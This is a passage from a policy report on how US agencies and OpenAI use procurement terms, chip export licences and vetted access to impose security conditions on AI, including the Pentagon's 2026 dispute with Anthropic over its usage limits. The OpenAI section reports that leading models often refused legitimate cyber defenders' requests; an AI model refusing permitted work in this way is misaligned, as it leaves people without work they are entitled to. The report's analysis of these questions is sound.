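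President Trump extended the policy in a national security memorandum on 5 June, 12 days before GSA published the draft without the ban. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* says the memorandum directs national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, and to ensure no company can block or disable an AI system they use. So a developer could keep its usage policy when selling to a civilian agency under GSA's clause, but risk losing a military contract over the same usage policy.

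The argument for the government's position is that elected officials and the law, not the vendor, should decide how public agencies use a tool, and that an agency can't rely on software that might refuse a lawful order in an emergency. But the developer may know more than the agency about where its model fails. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, an academic critique of the January memo, argues that "any lawful use" terms shift responsibility for managing risk to the government. A government that takes on that responsibility needs to be able to test the models itself. The critique also says the memo treats testing and evaluation as obstacles that officials can waive.

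### What the terms protect

The final GSA clause contains more about data than about anything else:

| Purpose | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Data protection | No training on government data without permission; limits on where vendors store data and who sees it; separation from other customers' data; deletion when the contract ends; notice of incidents within 72 hours |
| Political neutrality | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective; government tests for bias and unsolicited ideological content |
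| Safety | Government tests for safety; notice within seven days of changes that weaken safeguards; a way for staff to oversee and stop the system; a summary of the steps it records; suspension at any time |

The data terms give vendors specific duties, such as deleting files, while the safety terms mostly give the government information and the right to end the contract. For example, a vendor may weaken its model's safeguards as long as it tells the government within a week.

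GSA has removed nearly all mention of political neutrality from its clause, but M-26-04 still requires each agency to include the two principles when it orders an LLM. A vendor on a GSA contract may therefore find them in an agency's order instead.

The commitment on public reporting comes closest to being enforceable of the eight made in 2023. M-26-04 calls for a model summary that typically covers known risks, and the Energy Department's clause requires vendors to document capabilities, limits and risks. But the vendor gives these documents to its customer and does not have to publish them. The commitment on sharing information has also become partly binding, since vendors must report incidents and weakened safeguards. A report about one agency's system is still much narrower than the original promise to warn governments and competitors about dangerous capabilities.

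The terms cover less of the commitment on red-teaming. M-26-04 mentions red-teaming only as a way to find bias. The Energy Department can ask what adversarial tests a vendor ran, and GSA can run its own safety tests, but none of these terms requires a developer to check before release whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. Bias tests and data terms cover parts of the commitment to study risks to society, including discrimination and privacy.

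Federal contract terms do not directly support the other four commitments. GSA's clause protects the government's data, not the developer's weights, although the security controls on an approved cloud service may protect both. M-26-04 tells agencies to avoid asking for weights where they can, which is reasonable because each extra copy could be stolen. An agency could still ask for proof that a vendor protects its weights. Without such a term, federal contracts do not directly address weight security, the commitment on which the companies scored worst.

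Contracts also cover a narrower set of models than the 2023 commitments, which applied to a company's most powerful new models regardless of who bought them. Contract terms don't bind a developer that sells nothing to the government, however powerful its model. A developer that does sell to the government could offer it a carefully controlled version and release a riskier one to the public.

GSA seems to have had plenty of leverage over data and reporting, since much of its first draft survived contractors' objections. Contractors got narrower definitions and kept more of their intellectual property, but GSA kept the limits on training and the 72-hour deadline, and strengthened the power to suspend. It dropped the ban on refusals and most of the neutrality language, but it may have changed its mind about these, so their removal doesn't prove that vendors could have resisted them.

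Vendors did not get the phased timetable that PSC had requested, and the final clause took effect three weeks after GSA released it. Medicare and the Defense Department had started with a subsidy or a year of reporting, but GSA did not. It could move quickly because many of the terms resemble what large vendors already do for business customers. A requirement to test every new model for dangerous capabilities would cost developers more and might need more time, and GSA would have to find someone able to judge the results.

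## Chip export licences and access to AI models as security conditions, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026 the US government attached security conditions to export licences for advanced AI chips, and OpenAI set them for access to its models' strongest cyber functions. A federal agency buying a chatbot can threaten to spend its money elsewhere, but a licensor's power depends on whether applicants can get the same thing without its permission. Data-centre operators that disliked the government's terms could consider Chinese chips, and security teams that OpenAI turned away could try other models.

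Suppose an operator would earn $100 million a year using American chips, and the licence conditions would cost it $20 million, leaving $80 million. If the best foreign chips would earn it $70 million, it accepts the conditions. If those chips improve enough to earn it $85 million, it refuses. The licensor can then ease its conditions or make the foreign chips less attractive, and the US government has tried both.

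A government licensor also tends to give up less than a buyer does when it carries out a threat. When the Commerce Department refuses an export licence, the chipmaker loses the sale, but the department gives up nothing it needs.

### The January 2025 offer

A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department offered foreign data centres a trade. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), operators that met a list of security standards could import far more AI chips than those that did not. The bureau (BIS) is the department's export licensing office. A fact sheet, the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives most of the limits, measured in advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models:

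| Who wanted the chips | How many they could have |
|---|---|
| Buyers in 18 close allies and partners | No limit |
| Buyers of up to about 1,700 GPUs | No licence needed, and the order did not count towards a national cap |
| "Universal" verified operators, based in the US or a close ally | Up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group, and 25% in all such countries together |
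| "National" verified operators, based in other countries that were not of concern | Up to 320,000 GPUs over two years |
| Unverified buyers outside the allied group | 50,000 GPUs per country, or 100,000 if their government signed an agreement with the US |
| Buyers in countries of concern, such as China | Normally none of the most advanced chips |

A national verified operator could buy over six times as many chips as all the unverified buyers in a country combined. But the detailed conditions from the Bureau of Industry and Security also required the operator's government to have signed an agreement with the United States, so a company with excellent security could still fail to qualify.

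The security conditions were unusually specific:

- **Computer systems:** controls consistent with FedRAMP High, the programme's strictest level. An outside assessor that had already certified a cloud service at that level had to confirm compliance every year.
- **Buildings:** no windows in the server area, and either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- **Staff:** vetting for anyone with unescorted access, and a bar on people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another country under a US arms embargo.
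- **Chips:** a count for each site twice a year, including losses and resales, and a report of any theft in transit within 30 days.
- **Model weights:** storage on dedicated machines, with limits on how fast data could leave through any connection.
- **Suppliers:** no dependence on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in China or other embargoed countries.

The last condition required an operator that accepted the offer to give up Chinese equipment. This protected the data centre and also the licensor's leverage, because giving up the equipment would make it harder for the operator to leave later.

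To get verified status, operators of foreign data centres would also have had to meet many of the CISA cybersecurity goals that the health department had drawn on for its hospital list, though the goals remained voluntary for hospitals.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet the standards for data centres, AI security and staff vetting. BIS could revoke an operator's status in one country or worldwide, so a lapse at one site could threaten a large company's expansion everywhere.

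### Why the rule never applied

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration abandoned the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The Bureau may have counted the security standards among the burdens, but it did not criticise any of them individually in the announcement.

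BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, which took 18 months. As a result, nobody learned whether operators would have paid for guards, audits and staff vetting in return for more chips.

On the same day, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Chinese AI chips, naming Huawei's Ascend line. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists guidance applying General Prohibition 10 to Chinese chips, which bars companies from dealing in goods they know were made or exported in breach of US export rules. In the earlier example, if this legal risk reduced the value of foreign chips to the operator from $85 million to $75 million, the operator would accept the American conditions again.

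### The terms for selling the H200 to China

In January 2026 BIS opened a route for selling some advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers each application individually if the exporter provides the following:

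| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The chip is no more powerful than the application claims | An independent US laboratory tests a sample from each shipment |
| Exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them | The exporter's certification and supporting data |
| Total computing power exported to China and Macau is at most half that shipped to US customers, for the same chip | The exporter's figures |
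| No military, weapons or blacklisted users, including by remote access | The exporter's confirmation, and the customer's description of how it screens users |
| BIS knows which companies from China and seven other places will use the chips remotely | A list based on information from the customer |
| The site is physically secure | A description of its security |
| A cloud provider will not pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission | The exporter's verification, through the customer if necessary |

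The only outside assessment takes place in the United States, before the chips are exported. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the sale. It can measure a chip's performance reliably but can't find out who will use the chip in China. To identify users, BIS relies on the Chinese customer's account, passed on by the American company that wants to make the sale. The 2025 rule would have required a yearly outside audit of operators in friendlier countries.

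BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but it does not commit to inspecting data centres. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that BIS also keeps its presumption against licensing chips sent to China from a third country. An exporter therefore can't avoid testing in an American laboratory by shipping from abroad.

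Several of the terms concern trade rather than security. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) traces the policy to President Trump's December 2025 announcement that Nvidia could sell to "approved customers" in China. The US government also takes a 25% cut, according to Loveless's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. This gives the government a financial reason to approve customers whose security is doubtful. If the cut applies to the full sale price, refusing a $1 billion order would cost the government $250 million.

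A licence gives the government no leverage over a customer that does not want the chips. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. Sacks had said this by the day BIS posted the rule, so the rule's detailed security terms are very unlikely to have caused the rejection he described.

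### From shipping chips to renting them out

A Chinese company does not need to import chips if it can rent them in a data centre in another country. BIS addressed this in November 2026 with an interim rule that also formally repealed the 2025 framework, including its scheme for verified data centres. Before the new rule, exports of advanced chips needed a licence if they were going to any of about 40 countries, or to a recipient anywhere with its headquarters in China or another restricted country, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

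An exporter now also needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a company from a restricted country with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is roughly the output of 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch. The limit covers linked data centres together, so a company probably could not avoid it by splitting one training run among several sites, though it might by renting small amounts of computing power from unconnected data centres.

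Exporters now also need licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies there are exempt but must report every month (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

The rule applies to chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre that later starts serving a restricted company above the limit must get permission for the new use. The exporter must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping. Katten goes further, saying BIS will presume the exporter knew of a prohibited use.

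The government has said little about enforcement. The November rule states that the 2025 framework "has never been enforced". Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so the new rule has had little time to produce results. BIS can deny future exports to operators that ignore the rule, and has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and the addition of companies to its Entity List, a list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods.

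### OpenAI as a licensor

OpenAI decides who can use its models for sensitive cybersecurity work. In August 2026 it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model, to vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been struggling because leading models often refused their requests. A request to write code that exploits a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a company testing its own network or a criminal attacking someone else's.

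In September OpenAI limited the full cyber functions of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers. They included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders could not judge how well it had chosen them. By November it had widened access through a programme called Daybreak, as OpenAI sets out in its guide for customers:

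| Type of access | Who can apply | Astra | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No special application | Normal safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Normal safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Before granting access, OpenAI checks who the applicant is and what work it plans to do, and paying does not guarantee approval. An individual must verify their identity and log in with a physical security key, which makes it harder for a thief to take over an approved account.

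Approved customers may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access or build it into products for their own customers. These limits resemble a ban on re-exporting chips, because they stop an approved customer from supplying access to people whom OpenAI has not vetted.

OpenAI can also withdraw access. It told existing individual users to meet the security-key requirement by 1 October 2026 or lose their place in the programme. Because the model runs on remote servers, OpenAI can enforce such a deadline without recovering anything from customers, though it can't take back a working exploit that a customer has already obtained. BIS can refuse to license the next shipment of chips but can't switch off a chip that has already reached a foreign data centre.

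OpenAI may not be able to tell who owns the system a customer is testing, which weakens it as an enforcer. A customer with a genuine security business could misuse the model against someone else's network and claim to have permission. OpenAI also gives up revenue whenever it refuses or expels a customer, and Fortune reports that the company considers sales for cyber defence a critical source of income.

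OpenAI's published criteria, which include identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity, are general. This lets OpenAI reject a suspicious applicant that meets every formal requirement, but an honest applicant may not know what to improve. The government faces a similar question in choosing the "trusted partners" that would get early access to advanced models under a 2026 executive order. One proposal described in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* calls for published criteria for choosing them.

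A company that OpenAI refuses can still use the standard models for tasks such as reviewing its own code. It could not use the restricted model itself, but it could hire an approved security firm to test its network, since OpenAI allows authorised testing. It could also apply to another developer.

It could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. It would need suitable hardware and might get weaker results, but nobody could inspect its requests or withdraw its access. Criminals can do the same. If an open model became as good at finding and exploiting flaws as the restricted one, OpenAI's conditions would no longer keep that ability from attackers and would mainly inconvenience defenders. The 2025 chip rule had the same limit because it restricted transfers of some closed models' weights but let developers publish weights freely.

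### Would customers buy elsewhere?

The main commercial objection to export conditions is that they encourage buyers to choose foreign suppliers, which then earn money to improve their products. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, made a related argument for allowing H200 sales to China. He said in a bureau statement that selling the chip there under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

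Supporters of the 2025 rule could reply that it did not restrict most customers. The Biden White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to need no licence, and buyers in the 18 allied countries faced no limits. The risk of losing the large operators it did restrict as customers depended on whether foreign makers could supply comparable chips in the same quantities.

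The Trump administration has also tried to make American products more attractive. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) announced a programme to help sell packages of chips, models and security measures abroad, which remain subject to export controls. An operator that values the whole package has more to lose by leaving American suppliers than one that only needs chips.

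The November 2026 rule instead makes some rival chips harder to produce. Factories and packaging firms need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the designer as approved or authorised, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This could slow competitors that rely on factories subject to US rules, but it also affects friendly countries. Designers headquartered in Israel, for instance, cannot qualify as authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

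### Can anyone check abroad?

A second objection is that BIS can't easily verify what happens in a foreign data centre. A Chinese company might rent chips through a middleman whose ownership records raise no suspicion. The False Claims Act is little help, because it generally concerns false claims for money, not false statements made to get permission. Export law does penalise such statements, but a customer in China may be beyond the reach of American courts.

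The 2025 rule would have partly answered this objection by requiring yearly outside audits and regular chip counts. Assessors had to have certified a cloud service at FedRAMP High, so qualified ones might have been scarce, as they were for defence contractors. But there are far fewer large data-centre operators than defence contractors, so the shortage should have been easier to manage.

The November rule makes the exporter demand information before it ships. This requires little work from BIS and gives the data centre a reason to cooperate, since it may not get its chips otherwise. The rule works less well if the data centre's own customers lie about who owns them. Host governments could check separately. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. If a site used much less power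 than its imported chips would need, that could show that some of them had gone elsewhere.

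## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: a buyer against a supplier's safety limits

In early 2026 the Pentagon used its power as a buyer to press Anthropic, an AI developer, to give up two safety limits, whereas Medicare and the card networks had used theirs to make suppliers adopt safety practices. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then banned Anthropic's model, Claude, from its systems and from its contractors' defence work, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using it. One court struck down most of these measures in August 2026, but another upheld the Pentagon's own ban in September, and that ban was still in force in late November.

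### The limits that Anthropic kept

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), drawing on the government's records and both sides' sworn statements. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the commercial product. Staff could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means using weapons that attack people without a human decision.

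At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Both limits were contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude Gov, and could not alter the model or shut it down once it was installed. It had to trust its customer to follow the terms, much as a buyer trusts a supplier's attestation.

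In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow the model "for all lawful uses". In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the same demand of all the department's AI suppliers. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits on different grounds. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models could eventually remove that objection. His objection to surveillance could be resolved only by new law. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to act lawfully would protect Americans less than it seemed to.

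### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later noted that the two threats conflict, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

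Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth then directed his department, also in a post, to make the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

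Hegseth's formal determinations came afterwards, dated 3 March and based on two separate laws. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had called Anthropic a national security threat, emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' defence work.

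### What a federal buyer may do

The lawsuits concerned what the Pentagon did beyond ending its own purchases from Anthropic. Nobody disputed that it could stop buying. Lin's preliminary injunction in March blocked the government's measures but expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers. A federal buyer can also usually end a contract for its own convenience. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, points out that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked law instead of winding down the relationship in such ordinary ways.

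The First Amendment limits the government's power to retaliate against a contractor for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

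The government argued that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public statements, had caused the designation. Lin disagreed. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and she found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute reached the press. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin also read a government filing as conceding that accepting the terms would not have been enough to avoid the measures, because the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said.

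Courts give the government more latitude over speech when it acts as an employer or a buyer than when it governs. Lin held that the Pentagon did not qualify for this latitude, because telling other companies whom they may deal with is an exercise of sovereign power, not contract management.

One of the two laws, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It does not let him bar the supplier from selling to other agencies, or force contractors to stop using it in work unrelated to those systems. Lin called Hegseth's wider ban a "secondary boycott".

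The government's lawyers defended a much narrower position than Hegseth's post, which, read alone, suggested that contractors had to drop Anthropic completely. According to the Wiley law firm's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon. It said they could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon forbade that by some other means.

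Section 3252 does not give a contractor the hearing it would normally get before the government bars it from federal work. Instead, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The department's rules also require a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. Lin found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. An obvious one was to change suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with.

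On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on its free speech and due process claims and held that the designation violated section 3252. She rejected a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

### The second exclusion law

Anthropic still faced the ban under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under this law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March, the day it sued in California.

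On 8 April the court declined to suspend the ban while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". But according to MeriTalk, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war.

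On 25 September the panel upheld the ban by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The result differed from California's partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently:

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
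| Does enforcing usage limits in good faith count? | No, according to the California court | Yes, according to the D.C. Circuit |
| Position in late November 2026 | Designation struck down | Ban in force |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, concluded that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, in the majority's view, the Act concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's reasons. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

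The two courts also differed on how much control Anthropic had over the product. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing its limits on the Pentagon. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

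Both descriptions can be accurate, because they concern different times. Anthropic cannot change a model that the Pentagon has already installed, and the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But Anthropic can train the next version to refuse more. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. These tests would probably catch a model that refuses often, but might miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

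The courts disagreed more directly on the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company had refused an essential contract term, not because of its advocacy. The majority also rejected the due process claim, reasoning that the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and let it contest the decision. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received the formal determination on 19 March, 16 days after the document's date. Hegseth had found an "urgent national security interest" in acting immediately. Anthropic said in a later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the majority excused the procedural shortfalls because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

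Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the ruling a contractor must agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Her concern applies to other developers too, because they commonly train their models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, teaching a model not to explain how to make nerve gas also counts as manipulation. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary would still have to find that doing so was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. But the majority accepted those findings about Anthropic, even though the company had offered to help replace its product.

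On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, with the petition still pending, the government urged the court to deny it (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (National Law Review) says contractors should treat the ban as binding in defence work until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

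### What each side stood to lose

The Pentagon had little leverage through its own contract. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $14 billion in February 2026. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of that revenue. Anthropic regarded the two limits as part of its founding purpose and could afford to lose the contract to keep them.

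The larger threat was to Anthropic's revenue from other customers. Suppose a defence contractor earns $50 million a year from the Pentagon, pays Anthropic $2 million a year for Claude, and could switch to another model for $1 million. It will switch to keep its Pentagon business, whatever it thinks of the dispute. If a hundred such contractors did the same, Anthropic would lose $200 million a year. Its own Pentagon contract could pay at most half that per year on average.

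Anthropic's losses therefore depend heavily on the ban's legal reach. If a tenth of those contractors' use of Claude served the Pentagon and they dropped only that part, Anthropic would lose $20 million a year. Under Hegseth's original wording, it would lose all $200 million. It might also lose suppliers, since cloud companies that served the military could not rent computers to Anthropic under that wording.

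Anthropic told the California court that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's average yearly maximum. This is the company's own estimate, made to win a lawsuit, but more than a hundred businesses did contact Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence.

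The threat neither made Anthropic give way nor stopped investors from buying its shares. The company raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing in November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. But this did not test the full threat, because Lin had blocked the government-wide order and Hegseth's wider ban within a month.

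The Pentagon also stood to lose from the dispute, because Claude was already running on its classified networks through Maven, a military system made by Palantir. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets for the war in Iran. The Post also reported that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic withdrew it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. The six-month phase-out fits that account, since the Pentagon could have stopped using Claude at once if it didn't need it.

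The Pentagon could bear to lose Anthropic because it had other suppliers. Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he expected at least one other developer, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

The Pentagon may have valued excluding Anthropic mainly as a warning to other developers. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company, and trade associations told her their members feared similar treatment. But the warning could backfire if it made developers reluctant to let the military depend on their products. The government also kept dealing with Anthropic where it valued the company's technology. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model that can find security flaws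 in software, and the National Security Agency had begun to use the model, according to news reports.

### Who decides how the military uses a model

In his February post, Hegseth defended elected control of the military and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". For example, Michael said in a court declaration that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing an incoming attack would not have time to wait for a supplier's response.

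The government also pointed to an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to RedState, media reports that Anthropic placed in the record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Lin found no evidence of what the executive's concern was, or that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit gave the episode more weight because it had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

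Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes the case more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it, because this creates uncertainty during operations.

Amodei replied in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In his view, the company was describing what its product could safely do, as a manufacturer might when refusing to certify an aircraft engine above a certain altitude.

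That comparison works for autonomous weapons, where Amodei's objection was about reliability. It works less well for surveillance, because Claude may be very good at sorting through Americans' data. Anthropic's objection to surveillance was a judgement about policy, and the Pentagon can argue more strongly that voters did not choose Anthropic to make it. But a company can decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong, and the Pentagon can buy elsewhere. The principle that elected officials decide how to fight gives the government good reason to reject a supplier's terms, but it does not explain why the supplier should also lose its other customers.

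The two sides disagree about what the terms forbid. Michael told CNBC in November that the terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to RedState's account of the appeal ruling, however, Anthropic had allowed weapons development. Michael may have been describing different terms, but outsiders cannot check because the government and Anthropic have not published the whole agreement.

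While both lawsuits were pending, President Trump used his memorandum of 5 June 2026 to order national security agencies to drop suppliers that repeatedly defy the "any lawful use" policy. Ending a contract is a much milder penalty than a supply chain designation because it doesn't affect the supplier's other customers. It would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year, but a start-up that sells only to the military could lose all its revenue. Because the order applies only to repeated defiance, it leaves a supplier some room for a single dispute. The memorandum also bans letting a company block or disable an agency's AI system, which leaves less room for compromise because some developers enforce their safety rules by blocking requests.

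### Policy made one contract at a time

The government and individual companies are settling questions about surveillance and lethal force through agreements that the public has no say in drafting. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer, thinks the argument over whether the Pentagon or Silicon Valley should control military AI misses this deeper problem. Because each developer negotiates its own terms, any protection Anthropic obtains disappears when the Pentagon changes supplier.

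Tillipman's main example is OpenAI's agreement. Anthropic wanted explicit bans that it could enforce, but OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and tied its limits on surveillance and weapons to existing laws and Pentagon policies. The Pentagon interprets those laws first, and may be the only one to do so before it acts. After a public backlash, Altman announced on social media an amendment under which the military would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could undo the promise. If an analyst investigates a foreign suspect and the model also compiles profiles of the suspect's American relatives, the Pentagon could say that the surveillance was unintentional.

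A developer has few ways to enforce even a clear limit. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees with the government must usually keep working and seek money later, perhaps years after the disputed use. The AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main procurement rules. If so, the standard dispute process applies only if the parties wrote it into the agreement. The developer could end the agreement, if its terms allow, but by then the military would already have used the model for the disputed purpose.

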